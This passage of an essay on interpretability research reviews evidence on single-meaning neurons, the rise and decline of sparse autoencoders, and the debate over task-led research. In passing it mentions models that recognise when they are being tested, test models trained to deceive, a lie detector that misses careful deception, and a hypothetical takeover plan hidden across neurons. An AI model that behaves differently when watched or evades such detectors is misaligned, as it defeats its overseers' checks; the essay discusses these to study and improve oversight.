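In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more systematic test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that people can ignore most weak activations when working out what a neuron usually does.

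Next, they traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron's main mode was for Colorado, and it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these descriptions to predict the neurons' activity. It could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing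 those activations could have repaired.

### Doubts about the new evidence

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the essay a solid contribution but notes that the earlier figure of 1.7% and the new figure of 90% are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and even the two figures for GPT-2 XL use different standards. The 2023 project measured how well an explanation predicted a neuron's activity, whereas the new figure depends on someone's judgement about what counts as one main meaning. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from that judgement.

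The 90% for Qwen also counts poles instead of whole neurons. A neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative can count as two clean poles. Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations one includes, and that it is closer to 97% for strong activations in the small samples he has studied more closely. Latents, including the Arabic one, also look better when people consider only strong activations. A fair comparison would have annotators grade neurons and latents from the same model, over the same range of strengths, without knowing which were which.

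Neel Nanda's doubts go beyond the percentages. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters for cases like the V-shape neuron. Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that this neuron does still detect cats and cars, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. "V shape" may explain well why the neuron responds to both, but nobody can tell from that neuron alone whether the model has seen a cat.

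Nanda also doubts that interpreting neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete understanding of a model. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might be part of a plan to take over the world when they are active together. Accurate descriptions of each neuron would not reveal the plan. The same objection applies to latents if a model's behaviour depends on combinations of them.

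Others were more dismissive. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. In the view of Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, people can so far explain under 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Dean Ball was much more hopeful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, though he warned that Cammarata may be wrong about neurons or about what follows from his view of them.

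Goodfire also has a financial interest in the claim. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Independent tests of the neuron descriptions would therefore be especially valuable.

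### What follows for SAEs

If Cammarata is right, there is little reason to train an SAE on a layer of neurons. The neurons reproduce the layer's activity exactly, and there is only one set of them, whereas retraining an SAE can produce a different dictionary. The neurons would still need labels, as SAE latents do.

His evidence applies less directly to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Many SAEs are trained on it, including those used for Golden Gate Claude and in Korznikov and colleagues' main experiments. The residual stream has no neurons, so a researcher who wants to break it into concepts still needs some way to choose directions.

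There is also evidence of superposition outside the neurons. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They found that the models represented every token, using directions that overlapped. Some overlap is unavoidable when tens of thousands of tokens share a few thousand dimensions. Such overlap is compatible with most neurons having one main meaning.

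Conversely, a neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be orthogonal without lining up with individual neurons. Suppose one feature activates two neurons equally, and another raises the first neuron and lowers the second by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, even though two neurons are enough to represent two features without interference. An SAE or a simpler change of axes could help in such a case, even if superposition is rare.

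Cammarata may therefore be right about most neurons in large models while SAEs remain useful elsewhere. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects a mixture of tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he suggests reading neurons fairly directly, using another method for attention, and breaking the residual stream into small groups of directions. This last method is meant to avoid some of the problems of SAEs, so it would compete with them in the residual stream too.

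Even if he is only partly right, neurons in large models are worth including as a baseline for practical tasks. Researchers could repeat AuditBench, or the search for differences between models' answers, using labelled neurons instead of latents and the same labelling budget. They could also test a soft-frozen SAE. If the neurons, the soft-frozen SAE and the fully trained SAE all revealed the same problems, full training would have added nothing to those tasks.

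## Whether the field invested too much

SAEs can be worth using once they have been trained even if developing them was a poor investment. Most experiments so far have measured how much an SAE helps with a particular task, often after someone else had paid to train it. They don't show whether SAEs deserved so much of the field's time and money between 2023 and early 2025.

Whether the field was right to invest in SAEs is a separate question from how the investment turned out. A bet with a 10% chance of returning 20 times the stake is a good one, even though it usually loses. Disappointing results therefore don't prove that researchers were wrong to try SAEs, nor would a few successes prove that concentrating on them was right.

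### What DeepMind decided

DeepMind's March 2025 decision was narrower than some accounts suggest. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were deprioritising "fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They kept SAEs as one of their tools, did not tell others to stop, and said they might return to this research if someone made progress on the main flaws. The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reported that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly limits the claim to SAEs.

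The team argued that the best reason to invest so heavily in SAEs was the hope that they would transform everything else interpretability researchers wanted to do. Once that looked unlikely, the team found the investment hard to justify, even if SAEs remained useful in places. It therefore speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". It also admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from one that better training could fix.

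Smith and colleagues still wanted some SAE research to continue. They recommended finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks instead of competing for better reconstructions at a given sparsity. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute. The Matryoshka SAE was an encouraging sign, because its small change to the training loss seemed to reduce absorption substantially. The team moved on to comparing models before and after training, studying test models that deceive, and interpreting models that reason in writing.

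In December 2025 the team announced a broader change in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

| | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team moved away from | Research on improving SAEs | The goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks |
| Main reasons | SAEs lost to simpler methods on practical tasks | Ambitious work had made disappointing progress, and newer models raised more urgent questions |
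| What it kept | SAEs as one tool among several | Any method that works, including SAEs for discovery |
| Advice to other researchers | Study why SAEs fail | Check progress on practical tasks, and try the simplest methods first |

The later post is harsher about how the team had worked. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to find a way to turn any activation into something people could interpret. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned that SAEs kept working on large models and that some designs gave better reconstructions, but it learned little about whether that goal was possible. Perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error implied about what SAEs could do.

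The team learned much more from practical tasks. These showed that its prediction about sparse probes on unfamiliar data was mostly wrong, and that SAEs can uncover unexpected things, such as latents that represent whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place. The team believes it could not have reached a confident conclusion about SAEs without such tests.

Google DeepMind counts the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit as another failed prediction. The team says that in 2024 it would certainly have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from recognising tests. It reports that the best steering direction in the audit came instead from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Anthropic's system card does not confirm this, but Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, commented on a draft of DeepMind's post.

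This is strong evidence that one capable team used a year badly, because the team is criticising its own work, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher who blogs as agarriga argues that people overreacted to DeepMind's announcement. He says SAEs never helped his own research, but he still considers them the best attempt so far to find the concepts a language model uses. DeepMind did not abandon SAEs either, and announced Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after its December post.

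### What people knew when they made the bet

In May 2023, before the main SAE papers, Olah described superposition as the obstacle his team was trying to remove so that other interpretability research could follow. He conceded that the longer-term path to understanding large models had been unclear. The investment was modest at that stage, with a few people testing a specific idea about superposition, and success would have helped many other projects.

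By the end of 2023, two groups had used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable latents in small models. The natural next step was to try the method on a large model, which Anthropic had done by May 2024. That experiment was expensive, but its outcome was uncertain and few others could have run it. Both the work on small models and the larger experiment were reasonable given the evidence available at the time.

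The case weakens after that, because researchers now had a method that worked at scale but no good comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks. Casper had pointed out this lack of comparisons before the Claude 3 Sonnet results appeared. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of AxBench, wrote in August 2024 that the field was converging on SAEs too quickly and without a record of successes to justify it.

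Potts later dated the period when the field almost entirely converged on SAEs from 23 May 2024, about when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, to 26 March 2025, when DeepMind changed direction. He recalls junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only possible approach to interpretability. He says a convincing mathematical argument might have justified a large investment before the experimental results were in, but that SAEs had no such argument. Sparsity makes a dictionary easier to read but makes its reconstructions less faithful. Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the dictionary is unique. The rational choice would therefore have been to divide the field's effort among several approaches.

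To see why this could matter, suppose six teams can choose among four approaches, including SAEs. SAEs have a 30% chance of being workable, and the other three have a 15% chance each. If an approach is workable, each team pursuing it has a 50% chance of succeeding.

| How the teams divide | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All six on SAEs | 30% |
| Three on SAEs and one on each alternative | 42% |

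SAEs are the best single option, but when six teams all work on them, the last three add little to what the first three would achieve, and all six fail if SAEs are unworkable.

The example leaves out that teams working on the same method can share software, trained dictionaries and advice. SAE research benefited from this, because dozens of groups could use Gemma Scope without training anything. This benefit justifies some clustering, but probably not as much as Potts describes. The degree of clustering is uncertain, though, because he offers recollections rather than a count of papers or staff. Research on probes and causal methods also continued throughout the period. Potts helped develop one of those causal methods, so he has a stake in the dispute.

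Potts also complains that people gave little weight to negative results until prominent SAE researchers began to express doubts, and that opinion then swung too far the other way. He compares this to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that a jigsaw is only good for cutting curves. He does not want interpretability as a whole to be blamed for the shortcomings of SAEs, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field against the claim that neural networks cannot be meaningfully interpreted.

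Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, replied to Google DeepMind's December post by calling the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blaming a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. He said he had been sceptical for years and had left interpretability out of an earlier list of important problems in AI safety. In a 2025 article quoted in *SAE vs. RepE*, he explained that some concepts may be spread too widely through a network for an SAE to isolate them, or that the network may not work with a neat set of human concepts at all.

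Hendrycks deserves some credit for saying this early, but a general prediction of failure is easy to get right because most ambitious research falls short of its aims. It would have been more informative to predict which uses would fail and which would work. His scepticism applied to the whole field, so it gave no particular reason to expect SAEs to do badly at steering but well at suggesting hypotheses about headlines. Casper's list was more useful because others could check each item.

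Well-informed people also still disagreed in the spring of 2025. A month after DeepMind's announcement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan of a model. He wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him that researchers were "on the right track". Anthropic had invested heavily in this research, so his optimism is not independent evidence, but it makes it harder to argue that everyone should have seen the disappointment coming.

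The early investment in SAEs looks reasonable. The expansion from mid-2024 is the hardest part to defend, because by then researchers could have tested SAEs against simple baselines, but many of them worked on improving reconstruction instead.

### What it cost

Nobody has published the cost of the whole agenda. Potts has estimated the cost of one large part of it, the training compute for Gemma Scope, at $210,000 to $350,000. His assumptions are as follows:

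- Gemma Scope used 20% as much training compute as GPT-3. The project's paper puts the figure at "over 20%".
- GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so Gemma Scope took about 6.3 × 10²².
- The hardware was Google's TPU v5e chip or something similar, with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- The chips ran at half their peak speed, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- Renting one chip costs between $1.20 and $2.00 an hour.

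Dividing 6.3 × 10²² operations by 10¹⁴ per second gives 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds of chip time, or about 175,000 hours. Multiplying by the two prices gives his range.

Several of these choices probably make the estimate too low. Potts assumed calculations at 16-bit precision but believes that Gemma Scope used 32-bit precision, which is slower. He also left out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and the cost of storing about 20 pebibytes of them. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing all of them would cost about $450,000 a month. On the other hand, Google owns its chips and would not have paid rental prices.

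Researchers' time probably cost more than compute. Eight people signed DeepMind's March post. If each had spent half of 2024 on SAEs, and employing a researcher cost $500,000 a year (both invented figures), the total would be $2 million, or roughly six to ten times Potts's estimate. Money may not be the best measure of their time, because a laboratory that can buy more chips still cannot quickly hire more people with years of experience in interpreting models.

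Potts also argues that the money used to train SAEs could pay for thousands or even millions of small supervised models, so SAEs are less suited to open-ended exploration than their supporters claim. This is a fair objection to training a new SAE for each project, but it applies less to a public collection that many groups reuse. Supervised models also still require someone to decide what to look for.

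### What the work left behind

Even a failed research agenda can have useful by-products. Supporters of SAEs can point to new methods, public tools, trained researchers, and negative results that steer others away from dead ends. Each counts in favour of SAE research only to the extent that it would otherwise have come later or not at all.

Negative results are useful, and tests of SAEs also drew attention to how good the alternatives were. Smith and colleagues had not expected linear probes to detect harmful requests so well, and concluded that developers could already use them to monitor leading models cheaply. But much of the value of learning that SAEs do worse than probes goes to people who would otherwise have kept investing in SAEs, and the field would have needed that information less if it had invested less in them.

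The field could also have learned this for less money. Potts says his group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget. However, AxBench used the Gemma Scope SAEs, as did most of the other influential tests. Someone had to train good SAEs on a capable model and release them before anyone could show convincingly that SAEs fell short of expectations. The release of Gemma Scope is therefore easier to defend than the competition over SAE designs at the time.

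The closest descendants of SAEs are transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one part of a model from that part's input, so its latents describe a step of computation. A crosscoder reads from several layers, or from more than one model, and uses a single set of latents for all of them. Researchers are unlikely to have invented either without first working on sparse dictionaries.

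Attribution graphs combine such latents with estimates of how they affect one another. They also include an extra node for whatever the latents miss, an idea from Marks and colleagues that agarriga describes. The latents probably account for an answer if this node has little effect on it, but a large effect means the explanation is incomplete. The finding that a model plans its rhymes in advance came from this line of research.

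Transcoders and crosscoders would be a better legacy of SAE research if they avoided the weaknesses of SAEs, but so far there is little sign that they do. Smith and colleagues did not expect them to make a major difference soon either, and DeepMind's later post reports that they have similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs. Potts thinks they also share SAEs' basic assumption that a sparse copy of a model can be faithful enough to explain it.

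The link between SAEs and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, is weaker. Bills and colleagues had already used language models to explain neurons before the main SAE papers, so researchers might well have developed NLAs from that work. NLAs also depend on language models that can write good descriptions, and these models would have improved without SAEs.

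The following table gives rough guesses, informed by the history, about how much later results would have come without a large SAE agenda. Someone with inside knowledge could reasonably change them.

| Legacy | Reason to think it would have come anyway | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE method | Two groups developed it in 2023, and others had used sparse autoencoders on word vectors in 2017 | Months |
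| Transcoders and crosscoders | They are modest changes to the SAE | Months after someone else developed SAEs |
| Attribution graphs | Researchers already traced circuits by hand, and some have since traced connections between neurons | Perhaps a year or two |
| NLAs | Language models were already explaining neurons | Little or none |
| Public dictionaries and websites | Other methods would have needed public tools too | Unclear, since they would have been different tools |
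| Trained people | Many would have learned similar skills on other projects | Little for most people |
| Evidence about the limits of SAEs | A smaller programme could have run the same tests | Possibly negative, if tests had come first |

Google DeepMind says that interpretability researchers' skills, such as manipulating activations and testing competing explanations of a model's behaviour, transfer well to other safety work. That is plausible, but people could have learned the same skills from probes, causal experiments or careful work with prompts. SAEs deserve more credit for bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Golden Gate Claude may have attracted some of them, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

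If researchers had compared SAEs with baselines from the start, they might have reached DeepMind's conclusions before 2025. If so, the way they pursued the agenda delayed its most useful result.

Marks thinks rough interpretability should already be useful, so he defends SAEs differently. He told critics that he had always treated them as "fancy clustering" loosely connected to how a model works. On that view, missing latents and imperfect reconstructions matter less than they do if the goal is to list every concept. He accepted that people who had wanted such a list should now think much less of SAEs. But his view also means that supporters can't blame a shortage of practical results on unfinished dictionaries.

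### Curiosity-led and task-led research

DeepMind's remedy is to tie research to what it calls a proxy task, a practical test on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones. For example, a future model might behave well only when it recognises a test, so a proxy task is to suppress that recognition in a current model and see how it behaves. Researchers may still explore freely, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a prediction or task that would show whether they have learned anything. It also recommends trying prompts, probes and simple steering before more complicated methods.

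Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that this way of thinking steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories, and that requiring a plausible path to impact within ten years would have made their work look pointless. Ngo worried that much of AI safety had given up on deep understanding in favour of small improvements, though he considered DeepMind's approach more principled than most such work.

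Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can greatly reduce the risks from AI should generally prefer it. He thought work such as monitoring what models write while they reason could prevent a catastrophe. Neel Nanda largely agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" AI safety, but thought incremental work could reduce the risk a lot. He said a major shift in understanding might reduce it more, but researchers might also waste a lot of time looking for one.

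Ngo had called the work he criticised "marginalist", but he later withdrew the word because it mixed up two complaints. One was that some people had stopped trying to make models safer and were mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians. The other was that people who did try to make models safer relied on engineering instead of science. He feared that task-led interpretability would start as engineering and drift towards persuasion. Shah answered that what Ngo called engineering includes much of what most people would call science. Much of their disagreement was about how much understanding safety requires, and results about SAEs cannot settle that question.

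Bau (2025) makes a related argument in *In Defense of Curiosity*. Bau thinks AI gives people a chance to study what thinking is, and that they should take it even without a practical reason. The essay compares this to Galileo's use of Venetian glass. In 1600, glassmakers in Murano, Venice, were making spectacles, which had enormous practical value. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships up to fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

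A reader of Bau's essay objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been interested in whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Galileo's telescope could also be tested on distant ships, because anyone could wait a few hours and check that a ship it had shown was real. This gave Galileo evidence that the telescope worked before he relied on it for things nobody could check. SAE researchers lacked a comparable test for most of 2024.

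Ngo's defence of curiosity-driven research does not cover much of the disputed investment. Researchers who compared dozens of SAE designs by reconstruction and sparsity were trying to improve those metrics rather than exploring open-ended questions about how models work. It was unclear whether better scores would lead to better understanding. Ngo's argument better supports the first experiments on superposition, or studies of what a particular latent reveals.

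Google DeepMind's team accepts that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work and that part of the field should do it. But it wants more researchers to move towards practical tasks because it thinks undirected work already attracts more people than its results justify. Members of the team disagree on the balance. The audit that the team uses as its main example came from a group that relied less on practical tasks. Lindsey told the team that practical tasks helped him check a result but were not very helpful while he was looking for one.

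Another commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the early progress in AI, and so had helped create the dangers that safety researchers now study.

Practical tasks can also mislead, since a method can do better on the task without getting closer to the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team recommends regularly asking how the task might differ from the real problem, but that gives no clear signal for when to abandon it.

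Future models make this question harder to answer. A commenter noted that choosing how a model's answer begins can uncover secrets partly because current models don't check for this technique, and that it may fail on more capable ones. Judging methods only by today's results could therefore lead researchers to drop ones they will need later. The commenter proposed training test models to check for the technique, to find out in advance which methods would still work. Nanda thought such models were useful for narrow questions like this one, but preferred to study real models when they already show the problem.

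In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries that teams trying both to learn how a model works and to improve a practical result may drift away from the first goal. Such teams do the extra work of studying activations but must compete with methods that don't. Their projects then survive because their results improve, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Yogesh's example is the NLA, which may help an auditor but can't show which part of an activation led to a given description.

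A well-chosen task can avoid some of this by testing understanding directly. If researchers think that a model refuses requests because of one direction in its activations, they can test this by removing that direction and checking whether the model complies. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, proposes a more demanding test. Researchers would write explanations of a model's features, use them to predict the activations, and run the model using the predicted activations. If the model still worked as well, the explanations would have captured what matters. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which leaves a lot of room to measure progress.

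Gao also shows that researchers can pursue full understanding without SAEs. His group trains small models whose parts have few connections, so that people can trace how they work. A well-known study from 2022 explained a simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, which have over 1,500 channels in total. Gao says his group can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is uneven, because the earlier study explained an existing model and his group built new ones that were easier to interpret. Still, his group's work is a concrete example of what people might have worked on instead of SAEs.

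### What an estimate of net value would need

An estimate for the whole agenda has to compare two histories, one with the large investment in SAEs and one without it. In simplified form:

net value = Σ vᵢtᵢ − A − E

Here vᵢ is the value per year of having result i, and tᵢ is how many years earlier the agenda produced it. If nobody would otherwise have found the result, tᵢ is how many years it stays useful. A is the value of what the same people would have produced on other projects. E is any money that would not otherwise have gone to research. Harmful effects, such as a false impression among policymakers that AI models are no longer black boxes, count as results with negative value.

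If the researchers who worked on sparse autoencoders would otherwise have done other research, their salaries are not an additional cost, because their employers would have paid them either way. Subtracting both their salaries and the value of that other research would count the same loss twice.

| Term | What people know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Potts's estimate for one project, and that one team spent much of 2024 on SAEs | Total staff time and compute across companies and universities, and how much of the money was additional |
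| Outputs (vᵢ) | Which methods, tools and findings came from the work, and how some compare with baselines | What any of them is worth in a common unit, especially for preventing rare disasters |
| Timing (tᵢ) | Two groups developed SAEs at about the same time | How long the later methods and findings would have taken |
| Alternative work (A) | Candidates such as probes, causal methods, simpler auditing tools and models with few connections | What the same people would have chosen, and how well it would have gone |

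The missing terms can determine whether SAE research was a net gain or a net loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year the results come sooner is worth $20 million, the alternative work would have been worth $30 million, and the extra spending was $5 million. SAE research would then have lost $15 million if it brought the results forward by one year, and gained $5 million if it brought them forward by two. It would break even at 21 months, and nobody can estimate the real delay that precisely.

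In safety research, when a result arrives can matter more than how many years sooner it arrives. Google DeepMind gives substantial weight to the possibility that AI will match people's general abilities within two to five years. In that case, getting a method a year earlier could be very valuable if it arrives in time to influence how companies build such systems, but almost worthless if it arrives afterwards. A misspent year would also do more harm, because researchers may not have many left.

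Judging whether the field invested too much requires estimating the return on only the last part of the investment, such as the work on new SAE designs after mid-2024. Even a reliable estimate for the whole agenda would not settle the question. The later work has fewer results, which are easier to list, and many of the people involved could say what else they had considered doing. DeepMind's account suggests that this work had a low return for at least one team. An estimate for the whole field would require other laboratories to publish how much staff time and compute they used on SAE designs, and which later results depended on those designs.
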